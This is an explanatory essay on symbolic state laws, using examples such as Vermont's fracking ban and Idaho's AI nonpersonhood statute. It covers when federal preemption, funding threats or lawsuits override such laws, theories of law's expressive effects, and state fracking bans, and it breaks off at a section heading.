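# Symbolic State Laws on Artificial Intelligence: When They Shape National Policy and When They Provoke Federal Override

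## What makes a state law symbolic, and what a national government can do about it

In a federal country, states or provinces pass their own laws alongside those of the national government, and some of these laws have very little practical effect. A legislature may ban an industry that has never operated in the state, or answer a legal question that nobody there has raised, but it still declares a position by doing so. People tend to call such laws symbolic, sometimes as an insult, but other states may copy them and the national government may override them.

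Laws in Vermont and Idaho are good examples of symbolic state legislation. In May 2012 Vermont became the first state to ban fracking, which means pumping fluid underground to crack rock and release oil or gas. The state had no known gas reserves, according to WBUR's *Vermont Bans Fracking, As North Carolina Advances Bill To Make It Legal* (2012). Ten years later Idaho became the first state to rule out legal personhood for artificial intelligence, in a sentence that also covers animals, "environmental elements" and inanimate objects. Legal personhood, which corporations have, lets an entity hold rights and duties in law. According to law professor Matthew Liebman's *Legislating Nonpersonhood* (2026), the bill's sponsor told a committee that nobody in Idaho was pressing for nonhuman personhood and that the bill was "proactive."

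### Five markers of a symbolic law

A symbolic law has little direct effect on conduct compared with the position it declares. Laws can be more or less symbolic, and five markers help to judge where a given law falls.

1. The state has nothing to regulate. Vermont had no gas industry, and Idaho had no one seeking rights for a machine.
2. Nobody enforces the law. It may lack a penalty, or an official with the job of applying it, or that official may leave it alone. Idaho's statute contains neither a penalty nor an enforcer, though a judge could still rely on it to dismiss a suit brought in the name of an animal or a computer program.
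3. The law has no legal force, because federal law controls the subject. A state code for the safe running of nuclear reactors would be an example.
4. The law has not taken effect. Its start date may lie years ahead, or it may contain a trigger clause, which delays the law until something else happens, such as other states passing the same law. Colorado's AI Act, signed in 2024, was still waiting for its start date when Estrada (2025), in *Artificial Authority*, used it as the main example of a state colliding with Washington over AI. Colorado repealed the act before it ever applied to anyone.
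5. The law repeats what firms already do. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer who writes on AI policy, makes this point about California's SB 53, a law on the developers of the most capable AI models. As Bullock (2025), in *Legal Obstacles to Implementation of the AI Executive Order*, describes it, SB 53 requires safety protocols of a sort that every such developer already writes and publishes. Even so, a law like that can have some effect later, since it stops a firm from quietly dropping the practice.

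Few laws are purely symbolic, and Vermont's fracking ban could have practical effects. Geologists told Stateline for *States Scramble to Regulate Fracking* (2012) that a shale formation in the state's northwest corner resembled the gas-rich shale across the border in Quebec, and the Vermont Department of Environmental Conservation's *Oil and Gas* page lists an exploratory well in that area as late as 1984. Vermont had no proven gas, but that didn't rule out finding some. The act also bars anyone in the state from collecting, storing or treating fracking wastewater, which can be trucked in from elsewhere, so it could bind people even if no company ever drilled a Vermont well.

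A state law can be symbolic even when the legislators who passed it were sincere, because the markers concern what the law does rather than what they intended. In the findings of *An act relating to hydraulic fracturing wells for natural gas and oil*, the Vermont General Assembly described its fracking ban as protection for drinking water and a chance to study the practice, and wrote that a later legislature should repeal the ban once fracking could proceed without risk to groundwater. That reads like an ordinary precaution, yet the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group that supported the ban, called it "a largely symbolic victory" in *Vermont becomes first state to ban fracking*.

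A state law that is symbolic at home can still be expensive for an industry elsewhere. The American Petroleum Institute, the oil and gas industry's main trade group, questioned whether Vermont's fracking ban was constitutional, which would be odd if it cared only about Vermont's gas. VPIRG, the group that campaigned for the ban, complained of lobbying, full-page advertisements and legal threats in *Vermont Bans Fracking* (2012). VPIRG had reason to make its opponents look powerful, but the industry did have something to protect. Stateline counted at least 127 fracking bills in 24 states that year, and officials in Michigan, where drillers were already interested in a shale deposit, had asked Vermont lawmakers for advice on a ban of their own. Some of the resistance may have been about Vermont's own shale, but the industry was probably more worried that other states would copy the ban.

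State laws on products can also reach firms in other states. A fracking ban applies only to wells inside the state, but a software rule applies to any firm that sells to the state's residents, wherever it is based. A company that sells in all fifty states may then face fifty sets of rules. Critics call this a patchwork, and it is usually the first argument made for federal action.

### How federal law displaces state law

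The Supremacy Clause of the U.S. Constitution makes federal law "the supreme Law of the Land" and binds state judges to it. Under the doctrine of preemption, a valid federal law overrides a state law that conflicts with it. The clause itself gives Congress no power, so Congress can preempt state law only when it is using a power the Constitution lists, such as the power to regulate commerce between the states.

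The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Preemption* (2023), a primer for members of Congress, divides preemption into express and implied. In express preemption, Congress states in the statute that it displaces state law. The federal vehicle safety law, for instance, forbids states to enforce motor vehicle safety standards that differ from the federal ones. Many statutes also include a savings clause, which protects certain state laws from displacement, and small choices of wording in these clauses decide cases. In 1991, the Supreme Court held that a federal pesticide law that saved the authority of a "State" also saved town ordinances, because towns exercise the state's power.

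Courts can find implied preemption even when a federal law does not say that it overrides state law. They infer it from the federal law's structure and purpose, and it takes two forms, field preemption and conflict preemption. Field preemption applies where federal regulation is so thorough, or the federal interest so dominant, that it leaves no room for state law. Nuclear safety and the registration of foreign nationals are two such fields. In 2012 the Supreme Court struck down an Arizona provision that made it a state crime to break a federal registration rule, even though the provision required nothing beyond what federal law already required. A state law that merely repeats federal law to make a point can therefore be struck down if it regulates a field reserved to the federal government.

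Conflict preemption applies when a person cannot obey both state and federal law, or when the state law is an obstacle to what Congress was trying to achieve. Courts interpret the first test broadly, so a company may win even if it could have obeyed both laws by withdrawing its product from sale. The obstacle test is looser still, and Justice Clarence Thomas has rejected it as inconsistent with the Constitution because it lets judges strike down state laws based on federal purposes that do not appear in a statute's text.

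The categories overlap, and a state law that survives one may still be preempted under another. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), the Court found that the vehicle safety law's express clause did not cover ordinary injury suits against carmakers, partly because of a savings clause. It then barred the suit before it because the suit conflicted with federal objectives. States get some help from the "presumption against preemption," under which judges should not read a federal statute as displacing traditional state powers over health and safety unless Congress made that purpose clear. The Court has applied this presumption inconsistently, and since 2016 lower courts have disagreed about whether it still applies to express clauses.

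### Floors and ceilings

How preemption affects a strict state law depends on whether Congress has set a floor or a ceiling. A floor is a minimum that states may exceed, and a ceiling is a limit that they may not. ChangeLab Solutions, a group that advises on public health law, gives the federal Clean Water Act as an example of a floor, since it displaces weaker state pollution standards and leaves stricter ones in place. According to a Duke University guide (2022), Congress usually sets a floor by combining an express preemption clause with a savings clause for stricter state rules.

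Symbolic laws are usually strict, because a legislature seeking attention seldom gets it with a moderate law. A federal floor sets only a minimum standard and leaves stricter state laws in force, so industries that dislike those laws ask Congress for a ceiling, which states cannot exceed. This kind of lobbying is called defensive preemption. An industry accepts, or even requests, a federal law to escape stricter or differing state laws.

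Congress can set a very low limit on how strictly states may regulate. In 2025 the House of Representatives' budget bill would have barred states from enforcing most AI regulation for ten years without putting federal rules in its place. The Senate removed the clause by 99 votes to 1. Hung (2026) argues in *State Autonomy in AI Governance* that so broad a ban strained the limits of permissible preemption, since it would have shut down state lawmaking whether or not it conflicted with federal law. That may overstate the constitutional problem, because in 1978 Congress freed the airlines from much federal economic regulation and barred the states from filling the gap, and that statute has stood. Hung argues more convincingly that the ban would have left AI with almost no regulator.

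Defenders of federal preemption want uniform rules for national businesses, written by expert agencies. Opponents want states to be able to experiment, and they want officials whom local voters can reach. In an argument included in the Congressional Research Service's survey, the law professor Roderick Hills holds that courts should be slow to find preemption even if states are poor regulators, because state laws force Congress to publicly address questions it would otherwise avoid. If Hills is right, a symbolic state law can be worth having for the federal debate it starts, even if it never governs anyone.

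### What Congress may not order

Congress may regulate people and companies, but under the anti-commandeering rule it may not order a state to pass a law, keep a law or lend its officers to a federal program. The modern rule dates from 1992, when the Supreme Court struck down a federal statute that required states either to take ownership of radioactive waste or to regulate it as Congress directed. Five years later the Court applied the rule to a law that made local police run background checks on gun buyers.

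*Murphy v. Nat'l Collegiate Athletic Ass'n* (2018) is the Supreme Court's fullest account of why Congress cannot give states orders. A 1992 federal statute forbade most states to "authorize" betting on sports. New Jersey wanted the business for its casinos and racetracks, so in 2014 it repealed its own ban for those places only, and the sports leagues sued. They argued that Congress had only forbidden New Jersey to do something, not ordered it to act. The Court called that distinction empty because Congress was controlling a state legislature either way, and the Constitution withholds from Congress "the power to issue orders directly to the States."

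According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Supreme Court Bets Against Commandeering* (2018), *Murphy* distinguishes valid preemption from commandeering by whom the federal law governs. Congress could in principle give gas companies a federal right to frack, which would override Vermont's fracking ban. It could not order Vermont's legislature to repeal the ban or state officials to issue permits. It could let Vermont choose between writing rules that meet a federal minimum and leaving regulation to a federal agency. *Murphy* left this arrangement, called cooperative federalism, intact.

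A statute like Idaho's is hard to override under this test because it directs the state's own institutions and regulates no company. A federal rule on private conduct would therefore have little to displace, unless Congress itself gave AI systems some legal status.

### Money and lawsuits

Congress can often use funding to get states to adopt policies it cannot order them to adopt. In *South Dakota v. Dole* (1987), the Supreme Court upheld a law that made some federal highway money depend on a state's adopting a minimum drinking age of 21. Estrada writes that such a funding condition must be clear, must relate to the purpose of the money, and must not be so heavy that it amounts to coercion. Because the spending power belongs to Congress, a federal agency that adds its own conditions is on weak legal ground. In November 2025, a federal court in Rhode Island struck down the Transportation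 Department's attempt to make its grants depend on help with immigration enforcement, finding among other things that Congress had never authorized the condition.

These threats carry weight even when their legal basis is doubtful, because so much money is involved. Bullock puts federal grants to state and local governments at about a trillion dollars a year, more than a quarter of it discretionary, meaning that agencies have some choice over who receives it. Even a state that expects to win in court may have to wait years for its money.

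The federal government can also sue a state, as it did in the Arizona case. If no federal statute preempts the state law, the suit would usually rest on the "dormant" commerce clause, a doctrine that judges have drawn from Congress's power over interstate trade. The doctrine mainly forbids states from favoring their own businesses over outsiders. The Supreme Court made broader challenges harder in a 2023 case about pork, and a ban that treats local and outside firms alike will usually survive.

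Preemption removes a law's force, while retaliation penalizes the state for having the law, through a lost grant, a lawsuit or the removal of some power. Funding threats and lawsuits are often reported as preemption, but if the state does nothing in reply, a preempted law no longer binds anyone, whereas a law that has only drawn retaliation still does. A lawsuit can be both, since a federal win voids the law and years of litigation burden the state whoever wins. The difference matters for symbolic laws because retaliation does not require a conflict with federal law, so a state can lose grants over a declaration that no federal statute touches.

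### Why an executive order cannot preempt

Presidents sometimes act against state laws without waiting for Congress, as President Trump did with state AI laws in Executive Order 14365 of 11 December 2025. An executive order cannot override state law by itself, although headlines often say it has. It is an instruction to federal officials, and the Supremacy Clause gives priority to the Constitution, federal laws and treaties but does not mention the president's instructions.

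In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the Supreme Court considered whether a president can override state law by memorandum. President George W. Bush had issued one requiring state courts to give effect to an International Court of Justice judgment about Mexican nationals in American prisons. The Court held that neither the judgment nor the memorandum was federal law that could displace the states' procedural rules, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Can the President Compel Domestic Enforcement of an International Tribunal's Judgment*. SCOTUSblog's *States win over President on criminal law issue* quotes the Court as saying that a president's power to act must come "either from an act of Congress or from the Constitution itself."

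A federal agency's regulation can generally preempt state law only where Congress has given the agency authority over the subject. An executive order can lead to preemption by directing an agency to write a rule or the Justice Department to sue, but the effort fails if no statute supports it. The White House in effect acknowledged this limit in March 2026, when it asked Congress to preempt state AI laws that impose "undue burdens." Just Security's *Beware the AI Preemption Trap* points out that this phrase has no established meaning in preemption law.

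An order can still change what states do. A governor who fears losing a broadband grant may veto a bill that no court would have struck down, and the legality of the threat then goes untested.

All of these tools require time and political effort from the federal government, and a law that does almost nothing in its own state seems a poor reason to spend either. Sometimes the federal government ignores such a law, sometimes other states copy it until it becomes national policy, and sometimes the federal government responds by imposing a ceiling on every state, including those that never passed anything. The outcome may depend less on the law's wording than on who outside the state stands to lose if it spreads.

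## How an unenforced law can change behavior, and why it can backfire

Economists who study law usually start from the penalty. Fines and prison terms deter people, so a law that nobody enforces should change nothing. Since the 1990s, some legal scholars have argued that people also respond to the position a law declares. They call this an expressive effect, meaning a change in beliefs, norms or behavior that a law causes apart from its penalties. If such effects are real and large, a state can influence people with a law it spends almost nothing on. The law can also provoke a reaction the state did not want, from its own residents or from Washington.

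### Norms, status and reassurance

The law professor Cass Sunstein popularized the idea in *On the Expressive Function of Law* (1996). The paper contrasts controlling behavior directly with "making statements," and argues that legal statements make most sense as attempts to change social norms. A common example in this literature is a Berkeley, California, rule that required owners to clean up after their dogs. The city hardly enforced it, yet many owners apparently began to comply. Such a rule can work because other pedestrians feel freer to object once the law is on their side, and owners would rather avoid the objection.

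Sunstein also argued that legislators should not enact a law as a statement if its consequences are bad, however noble the statement seems. This was something of a retreat. According to Adler's *Expressive theories of law* (2000), he had earlier allowed that a society might insist on an antidiscrimination law for expressive reasons without knowing whether it helped anyone. On Sunstein's later view, a symbolic state law that provokes a damaging federal response is a mistake.

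Some people may want a law even if it doesn't change anyone's behavior. The sociologist Joseph Gusfield argued in *Symbolic Crusade* (1963) that the American campaign against alcohol was partly a contest over status. In his account, rural, native-born Protestants wanted the law to endorse sobriety because that marked their way of life as respectable, whether or not other Americans stopped drinking. A group that values a law for the status it gives them will fight its repeal, even if repeal would change nothing in practice.

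The political scientist Murray Edelman was more suspicious. In *The Symbolic Uses of Politics* (1964), he argued that regulatory statutes often calm an unorganized public, which takes their passage as proof that somebody has dealt with the problem. The public then loses interest, and organized industries win the decisions that allocate money and rights. A ban on something that does not exist in the state might therefore build support for a stricter policy elsewhere, as Sunstein's theory suggests, or reduce demand for one, as Edelman's suggests.

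### Coordination without penalties

In *A Focal Point Theory of Expressive Law*, the law professor Richard McAdams (2000) explains how a law with no penalty could change behavior. He starts with situations in which people mainly need to match each other's choices. Two shoppers who lose each other in a department store and can't communicate would be happy to meet at any entrance, as long as they both pick the same one. They need a focal point, an option that stands out enough for each to expect the other to choose it. A law can supply one. On roads with no settled custom, a government that merely announces "Drive on the right" may get everyone to do so, since a driver who expects others to keep right has good reason to do the same.

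Most laws deal with people who want different things, so McAdams extends the theory to a smoker and a nonsmoker in an airport waiting area. Each can insist or yield. If both yield, each gets 1. If only one insists, that person gets 2 and the other gets 0. If both insist, the result is an embarrassing scene worth −2 to each. Suppose a nonsmoker thinks the smoker will yield with probability p. Insisting is worth 2p − 2(1 − p), or 4p − 2, and yielding is worth p. Insisting is better only when p is above two-thirds, so a nonsmoker who expects more than a third of smokers to insist does better to yield.

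In an airport where smokers always insist on smoking, a new no-smoking rule without a penalty seems hopeless, because nobody has reason to expect different behavior the next morning. McAdams suggests starting with seats that few people want. Suppose there are 100 seats and 50 passengers, ten of them smokers, and the state labels the worst 25 seats no-smoking. Nonsmokers who care about smoke will sit there, and smokers will stay away because better seats are free. The section stays smoke-free even though no smoker has obeyed the rule. A crowded day would undo this, but travelers who see no smoke in the labeled area may start to expect smokers to yield there, and nonsmokers may start to insist that they do. The state can then enlarge the section until it covers the terminal. McAdams concedes that only evidence can settle whether the new rule replaces the old custom.

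The theory applies only when people encounter each other and would rather avoid a conflict. Vermont's fracking ban created no such encounters within the state, because nobody was drilling there. Any focal effect would have to be on legislators in other states who want a policy their peers will recognize, which extends the theory well beyond drivers and smokers.

Legal definitions can change behavior without enforcement. McAdams observes that a statutory meaning for "parent" or "spouse" affects private dealings over jobs, insurance and medical decisions even where no legal penalty applies, because strangers can rely on a shared category. Racial definitions in the Jim Crow South likewise gave people shared categories for customs of exclusion. Idaho's provision denying personhood to AI is also a legal definition, but it gives few people a reason to change because it confirms what nearly everybody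 already assumes.

McAdams and Nadler (2003), in *Testing the Focal Point Theory of Legal Compliance*, tested the idea in the laboratory with a game like the smoker-and-nonsmoker one. A third party's message favoring one outcome tended to produce that outcome without any penalty, even when players could see that a random mechanical process had picked the message. A human speaker had a significantly stronger effect than the random device only when the experimenters had chosen the speaker on merit. However, the players did not have to overcome a settled custom, which is the hard part of the airport case.

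McAdams has a separate theory based on information, which the University of Chicago Law School's *Why Do People Obey the Law?* summarizes alongside his focal-point theory. Legislators depend on votes and have reason to learn what voters approve of, so people can infer something about their neighbors' opinions from a new statute. Those who dislike disapproval may then change their behavior. McAdams and Dhammika Dharmapala add that people can also infer what legislators know about a risk, as they might learn about the dangers of smoke from a smoking ban. For a law to work this way, people must find it believable as evidence, whereas a focal point only has to stand out.

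### Whether expression matters if it changes nothing

Elizabeth Anderson, a philosopher, and Richard Pildes, a law professor, defend a moral claim that does not depend on any of these effects. In *Expressive Theories of Law* (2000), they argue that a government should act in ways that express the right attitudes toward people. They give the example of a son who stays away from his mother's hospital bed. He acts well if he wants to avoid infecting her, but badly if he wants to spare himself unpleasantness. They apply the same test to legislatures, arguing that lawmakers who deny Black citizens the vote express contempt even if each of them feels none and only wants white votes.

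Adler had argued that the meaning of an official act has no basic bearing on whether the act is right. But Adler used "expression" for what an act communicates linguistically, while Anderson and Pildes used it for the attitude an act shows, which need not involve any message. A shoplifter's furtive glances, for example, express an intention the shoplifter would rather hide. In a reply, *Linguistic meaning, nonlinguistic "expression," and the multiple variants of expressivism*, Adler agreed that the two sides had "failed to join issue" and took no position on Anderson and Pildes's version of expressivism.

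If Anderson and Pildes are right, a legislature could have a good reason to pass a law that affects nobody, simply because the law takes the right position. They also think attitudes explain much of American federalism. They argue that courts strike down state laws favoring local business because the laws' purpose is protectionist, not because the laws are inefficient. Such laws are also likely to provoke "cycles of resentment and retaliation" among states, though a court can act without proof of retaliation.

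Anderson and Pildes read the ban on commandeering the same way. They argue that Congress claims superior competence over a subject when it preempts a field, but turns state officials into subordinates when it orders them to legislate. This is a decent answer to critics who dismissed the ban as etiquette because Congress can usually get what it wants by preempting a state or paying it. It offers little help to a state whose law has been validly preempted.

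### What happened when Swiss cantons dropped a token fine

For a long time, the evidence on whether unenforced laws change conduct consisted mostly of stories like Berkeley's. The economist Patricia Funk pointed out that Berkeley's streets might have been getting cleaner anyway, since nobody had compared them over time with those of a city without such a law. Funk (2004), in *Is there an expressive function of Law?*, found a better test in Switzerland. In 1951 five cantons, the Swiss equivalent of states, legally required citizens to vote and fined those who did not, usually one franc, or less than a dollar. Four of the five later abolished the duty, at different times.

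Funk followed turnout in national parliamentary elections in every canton from 1951 to 1999. The analysis controlled for permanent differences between cantons, nationwide swings in turnout, and age, education, unemployment and population. Abolishing the duty to vote cut turnout by about 10 percentage points on average, or about 6 when larger cantons were given more weight. A one-franc fine seems too small to explain that drop, so Funk looked at a much bigger practical incentive, postal voting. It saved people the trip to the polls, but turnout did not rise significantly when cantons introduced it. The published version, *Is There An Expressive Function of Law?* (Funk 2007), draws the same contrast.

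The fall in turnout varied widely by canton. Turnout fell by 16 to 18 points in Aargau and by roughly 5 to 11 in Thurgau and St. Gallen, but did not detectably fall in Zurich. Aargau had the highest turnout when it dropped the duty to vote, at around 80 percent, and across the four cantons the size of the fall closely tracked earlier turnout. Zurich had also raised its fine from one franc to ten while the duty was still in force, and Funk suspects that some citizens came to see the larger fine as the price of staying home.

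Four legal changes are a weak basis for a general conclusion. Without Aargau, the estimate that gives larger cantons more weight falls to about 3 points and is no longer statistically significant. Turnout in St. Gallen had already dropped sharply before the law changed, so falling turnout may have led to the repeal there as much as the repeal lowered turnout. When Funk let each canton follow its own long-run trend, only Aargau still showed a large and clear effect, although that method left little variation to measure. Even a one-franc fine reminded people of their duty every year, and the official who collected it knew who had stayed home.

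Austria provides some independent support, since its states changed their compulsory voting laws at different times. Hoffman, León-Ciliotta and Lombardi (2017), in *Compulsory voting, turnout, and government spending*, studied elections there from 1949 to 2010 and found that weakly enforced fines raised turnout by roughly 10 percentage points, with no detectable effect on government spending or election results. Gaebler, Potrafke and Roesel (2019), in *Compulsory Voting and Political Participation*, compared towns on either side of a border between two states with different laws and found an increase of 3.5 points. Neighboring towns are probably a fairer comparison than whole states, so the smaller estimate deserves some weight.

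These studies are good evidence that a law with a trivial penalty can matter. They are weaker evidence about new symbolic laws, because the voting duty was old, it covered something citizens did only every few years, and most people already thought they should vote.

### Perceived norms and private attitudes

A law can change what people think others believe without changing their own beliefs. The psychologists Margaret Tankard and Elizabeth Levy Paluck tested this around the Supreme Court's June 2015 decision legalizing same-sex marriage nationwide, in *The Effect of a Supreme Court Decision Regarding Gay Marriage on Social Norms and Personal Attitudes* (2017). In a controlled experiment, people who learned that a favorable ruling was likely became more supportive of same-sex marriage and perceived more support among others. But when the Court actually ruled, a five-wave survey of 1,063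 people found that perceived public support rose while personal attitudes did not change.

Most people in such a sample were never going to marry someone of the same sex, so the ruling hardly changed their legal position. Any change in their perceptions is therefore almost entirely expressive. It may still affect behavior, since people often act on what they think others will tolerate, but it gives opponents no reason to drop their opposition.

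*Same-sex marriage legalization associated with reduced implicit and explicit antigay bias* (2019), by the psychologists Eugene Ofosu, Michelle Chambers and colleagues, draws on about a million responses over twelve years. It covers both stated attitudes and "implicit" bias, which researchers infer from how quickly people pair words and images. Bias was already falling before legalization. Afterward, it fell faster in states that had legalized same-sex marriage themselves, but rose in states where the change came only from the national ruling.

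The result may mean that people accept a norm more readily from their own state than from Washington, but the study can't cleanly separate the effect of who made the decision from the effect of how ready residents were for it. The two groups of states differed in many other ways, and the months after the ruling were also the start of a divisive presidential campaign. Saying that states legalized same-sex marriage "themselves" is also imprecise, because judges, many of them federal, had brought it to most of the states that had it before June 2015.

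Some theoretical work suggests that people may resist such laws. Carbonara, Parisi and von Wangenheim (2010), in *Inexpressive Law*, use a mathematical model to show how a new law that runs against entrenched norms can fail to have its expressive effect. Nadler (2017) argues that group identity shapes how people respond to law, so the same statute may encourage one community and irritate another. *Expressive Enforcement* (UCLA Law Review) notes that much of a law's expressive impact depends on how officials enforce it. If a legislature passes a declaration and then ignores it, residents may conclude that it was never serious.

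A federal override could also backfire by making residents more attached to a state declaration if they see it as their own.

### Why an industry asks Congress for a rule

Companies seldom ask for regulation, but they may support a federal law when the alternative is a set of differing state laws. Congress passed strong air pollution laws in the late 1960s and in 1970, before environmental groups had much of a lobbying presence in Washington. In *Toward a Theory of Statutory Evolution* (1985), E. Donald Elliott, Bruce Ackerman and John Millian argued that this happened partly because environmentalists had been winning in the states. California had limited car exhaust and other states were considering their own limits, so carmakers faced stricter and inconsistent rules and preferred a federal standard. In 1967 Congress barred states from setting their own emissions standards for new cars,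 with an exception for California.

Elliott and his coauthors also offered a second explanation, based on competition between politicians. Once the environment had become a popular issue, President Nixon and Senator Edmund Muskie, a likely rival for the presidency, each had reason to propose stricter rules than the other. The result was a stricter Clean Air Act in 1970 than either might have chosen alone. So state action can prompt industry to seek a weak federal law that it then fails to get.

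After several states had set efficiency standards for appliances, manufacturers backed a 1987 federal statute that set national standards and displaced most state ones. The pressure for this defensive preemption was strong because the state rules covered products. A refrigerator maker that sells nationwide must either build different models for different states or build every unit to the strictest rule. A state rule on how a local factory operates creates less pressure, although local firms may still want a national rule that puts the same cost on their competitors.

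In *Timing and Form of Federal Regulation* (2007), J. R. DeShazo and Jody Freeman applied the argument to climate change. They argued that state rules would raise industry's demand for federal ones, and that when federal regulation came and what form it took would depend on what the states did first. California had by then passed limits on greenhouse gases from cars and a statewide emissions target, and a group of northeastern states was planning to cap emissions from power plants. In January 2007 several large companies joined environmental groups in asking Congress for national limits. The House passed a climate bill in 2009 that would have suspended state emissions-trading programs for some years, but the Senate never voted on it. Industry's demand for a federal rule isn't enough to get one passed, though it may be enough to get one onto the agenda.

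As with Vermont's fracking ban, companies have more to fear from larger states copying a law than from the law itself, and they can start worrying well before any state enforces such a law. So when Congress reacts to a symbolic law, it is not necessarily because the law is symbolic.

Roderick Hills thinks this pressure is good for national politics because it makes Congress face questions it would rather avoid. In *Against Preemption* (2007), Hills argues that the pressure has to come from businesses, since scattered members of the public rarely have the means to apply it. If courts leave a state law standing, a business that dislikes it must ask Congress for preemption and defend the request in public. If courts readily strike the law down, the business gets what it wants without that public debate, and Congress never has to take a position.

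The Senate's 99–1 vote in 2025 against barring state AI regulation illustrates Hills's argument well, because supporters of the ban had to ask for it openly and lost. The argument is weaker when an industry has other ways to fight state laws. A preemption clause can pass with little scrutiny inside a large spending bill that members feel they have to pass. An industry can also persuade a president to sue a state or threaten its grants, which doesn't require winning a vote.

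Jessica Bulman-Pozen and Heather Gerken describe a different source of state influence in *Uncooperative Federalism* (2009). They argue that states can dissent from within the many federal programs they administer. Their examples include Wisconsin, which used federal waivers to rebuild its welfare program before Congress rewrote the national one in 1996, and states that resisted parts of the USA Patriot Act, the counterterrorism law of 2001. The federal government has to take such dissent seriously because it relies on the dissenting states to run its programs. A symbolic law usually stands outside any federal program, so it lacks that leverage, but it also leaves the federal government no shared program to revise or withdraw in response.

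### Free gestures and costly ones

Signaling theory helps explain how much to read into a state's declaration. The economist Michael Spence set it out in *Job Market Signaling* (1973), using schooling as an example. An employer cannot see a worker's ability directly, but if able people find a degree easier to earn, the employer can infer something about ability from it, even if the courses taught nothing useful. A signal separates sincere senders from insincere ones only if the insincere find it too burdensome to copy.

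To apply this to states, suppose half the states that might ban an industry are committed to keeping it out and value a ban at 10, while the other half only want good publicity and value it at 2. If the industry has no local presence, a ban costs nothing and both groups pass one. An observer who sees a state pass a ban should still put the chance that it is committed at 50%. Now suppose the industry is present and a ban would cost 5 in lost jobs and taxes. Only the committed states pass one, so the observer can be sure that any state with a ban is committed. A cost of 1 would be too low to separate the two groups, because the publicity-seeking states would still pass a ban.

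In practice, a law that costs the treasury nothing may still lose a legislator votes or a donor. Even if neither bill ever binds anyone, an observer can therefore learn more from one that passes over loud opposition in an election year than from one that passes unanimously, perhaps only because nobody minded it.

Federal retaliation can make a symbolic law costly to keep. In the invented example, Washington could threaten to withhold 5 from every state that keeps a ban on an absent industry. States that passed bans for publicity would repeal them and committed states would keep theirs, so everyone, including other legislatures, would learn which states were serious. If the federal government wants a movement to look weak, it might do better to ignore it.

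A gesture can still be useful when the state making it has nothing at stake. In McAdams and Nadler's game, players coordinated around a randomly chosen message that carried no information about anyone's sincerity. If legislators elsewhere are already looking for a common model, an early bill from such a state might serve, just as any landmark can serve as a meeting place.

### Why a state may pass a law that costs the states as a whole

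The chance of federal override creates a problem for states as a group, which can be illustrated with another set of invented numbers. Suppose a symbolic law has a 10% chance of prompting a federal rule worth 100 to all the states together, and a 10% chance of provoking a broad preemption that stops all of them from regulating the subject, a loss of 150. The state passing the law bears a tenth of any national gain or loss, and its politicians get credit at home worth 3.

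| | All states together | The state passing the law |
|---|---|---|
| 10% chance of a useful federal rule | +10 | +1 |
| 10% chance of broad preemption | −15 | −1.5 |
| Political credit at home | not counted | +3 |
| Expected result | −5 | +2.5 |

The states together lose 5 on average, but the state passing the law comes out 2.5 ahead, so it passes the law. Even if the political credit counts as a real benefit, the overall loss is 2. The state would still pass the law if the chance of preemption rose to 25%, because it would come out 0.25 ahead while the collective loss grew to 27.5.

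The same incentive can also stop a state from passing a law that would benefit the states as a whole. A law with a 30% chance of prompting the useful federal rule and the same 10% chance of preemption would be worth 15 to the states together, but only 1.5 to the state that passes it. If that state's politicians would lose 2 at home by passing the law, they won't do it. The economist Susan Rose-Ackerman made a similar point about policy experiments in general in 1980, arguing that politicians will try too few new programs if they bear the risk while others are free to copy them. The numbers therefore suggest that states pass too many popular symbolic laws and too few unpopular ones, but they don't show that states pass too many overall.

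These examples assume that the federal response falls on every state alike, as a statutory ceiling does, but retaliation usually falls on the state that acted. If the state in the original example also faced a 10% chance of losing a grant worth 40 to it, its expected result would drop from a gain of 2.5 to a loss of 1.5. A funding threat can therefore stop a law that the larger danger of national preemption would not. The same threat would also stop the useful law in the reverse example, even if passing it did the politicians no harm at home, because the state's share of 1.5 is smaller than the expected grant loss of 4.

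## State bans on fracking and on new data centers

Vermont's fracking ban has stood for more than fourteen years, one of the longest tests of how the rest of the country treats a symbolic state law. Four other states have since barred fracking, and Congress has overridden none of them. City bans fared much worse, and their history may be the better guide to the data-center moratoria of 2026.

### Five states, most of them with little gas

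When Governor Peter Shumlin signed Vermont's fracking ban in May 2012, he argued that drinking water would one day be worth more than oil or gas. Very little happened in the state as a result. The American Petroleum Institute had questioned whether the ban was constitutional but never challenged it in court.

New York gave up much more. The Marcellus Shale, the formation that turned Pennsylvania into one of the country's largest gas producers, also runs under southern New York. In 2008 Governor David Paterson ordered a new environmental review of high-volume fracking, and the state issued no permits for it during the review, which lasted more than six years. In December 2014 the state's health commissioner, Howard Zucker, reported that the evidence on health risks was too uncertain to allow the practice, and Governor Andrew Cuomo's administration announced a ban. The environmental commissioner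 added that water-supply protections, setback rules and town ordinances would have put about 63 percent of the state's Marcellus acreage off limits anyway.

That ban rested on an agency's findings, which a later governor could have reopened. In 2020 the legislature wrote it into statute. Four years later a company proposed fracturing New York shale with carbon dioxide instead of water. The statute did not clearly cover that method, and the legislature banned it too.

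Boslett, Guilfoos and Lang (2016), in *Valuation of Expectations*, compared house prices on either side of the New York–Pennsylvania border before and after New York's pause on fracking. Properties in New York that were most likely to see drilling lost about 23 percent of their value relative to similar ones in Pennsylvania. The estimate depends on the two sides of the border being otherwise alike, but a law that affects prices that much is hard to call symbolic.

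Maryland had a small part of the same shale, under its two westernmost counties. The legislature paused permits until October 2017, then banned fracking outright in the spring of that year, before any company had fracked a well in the state. Governor Larry Hogan, a Republican who had spoken favorably of the gas as a candidate, signed the ban and said the environmental risks outweighed the benefits.

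Washington State had even less to lose when it banned fracking in May 2019. Energy companies had drilled exploratory wells in the east of the state in the 2000s and left without producing gas commercially. Supporters of the bill raised concerns about groundwater, as Vermont's had. Governor Jay Inslee was running for president on climate policy when he signed it, so the law had a national audience. Oregon passed a five-year moratorium on fracking the same year.

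In California, a major oil producer, a bill to ban fracking failed in a legislative committee in April 2021. Ten days later Governor Gavin Newsom told the state's oil regulator to stop issuing new fracking permits by 2024. The regulator soon began denying applications, and a formal rule followed in 2024. State officials put fracking at about 2 percent of California's oil output in 2021, although an independent scientific review in 2015 had attributed about a fifth of output to it. Drillers could still use other methods, and in 2025 the legislature made ordinary drilling permits in Kern County easier to get without lifting the restrictions on fracking.

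None of the big shale-producing states, such as Texas, Pennsylvania and North Dakota, passed a statewide ban on fracking. The closest to an exception is a 2021 ban by the Delaware River Basin Commission, an interstate body whose territory includes gas-bearing land in northeastern Pennsylvania. The governors of four states voted for the ban, and the federal government, which also has a vote on the commission, abstained.

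### Why Congress left the bans alone

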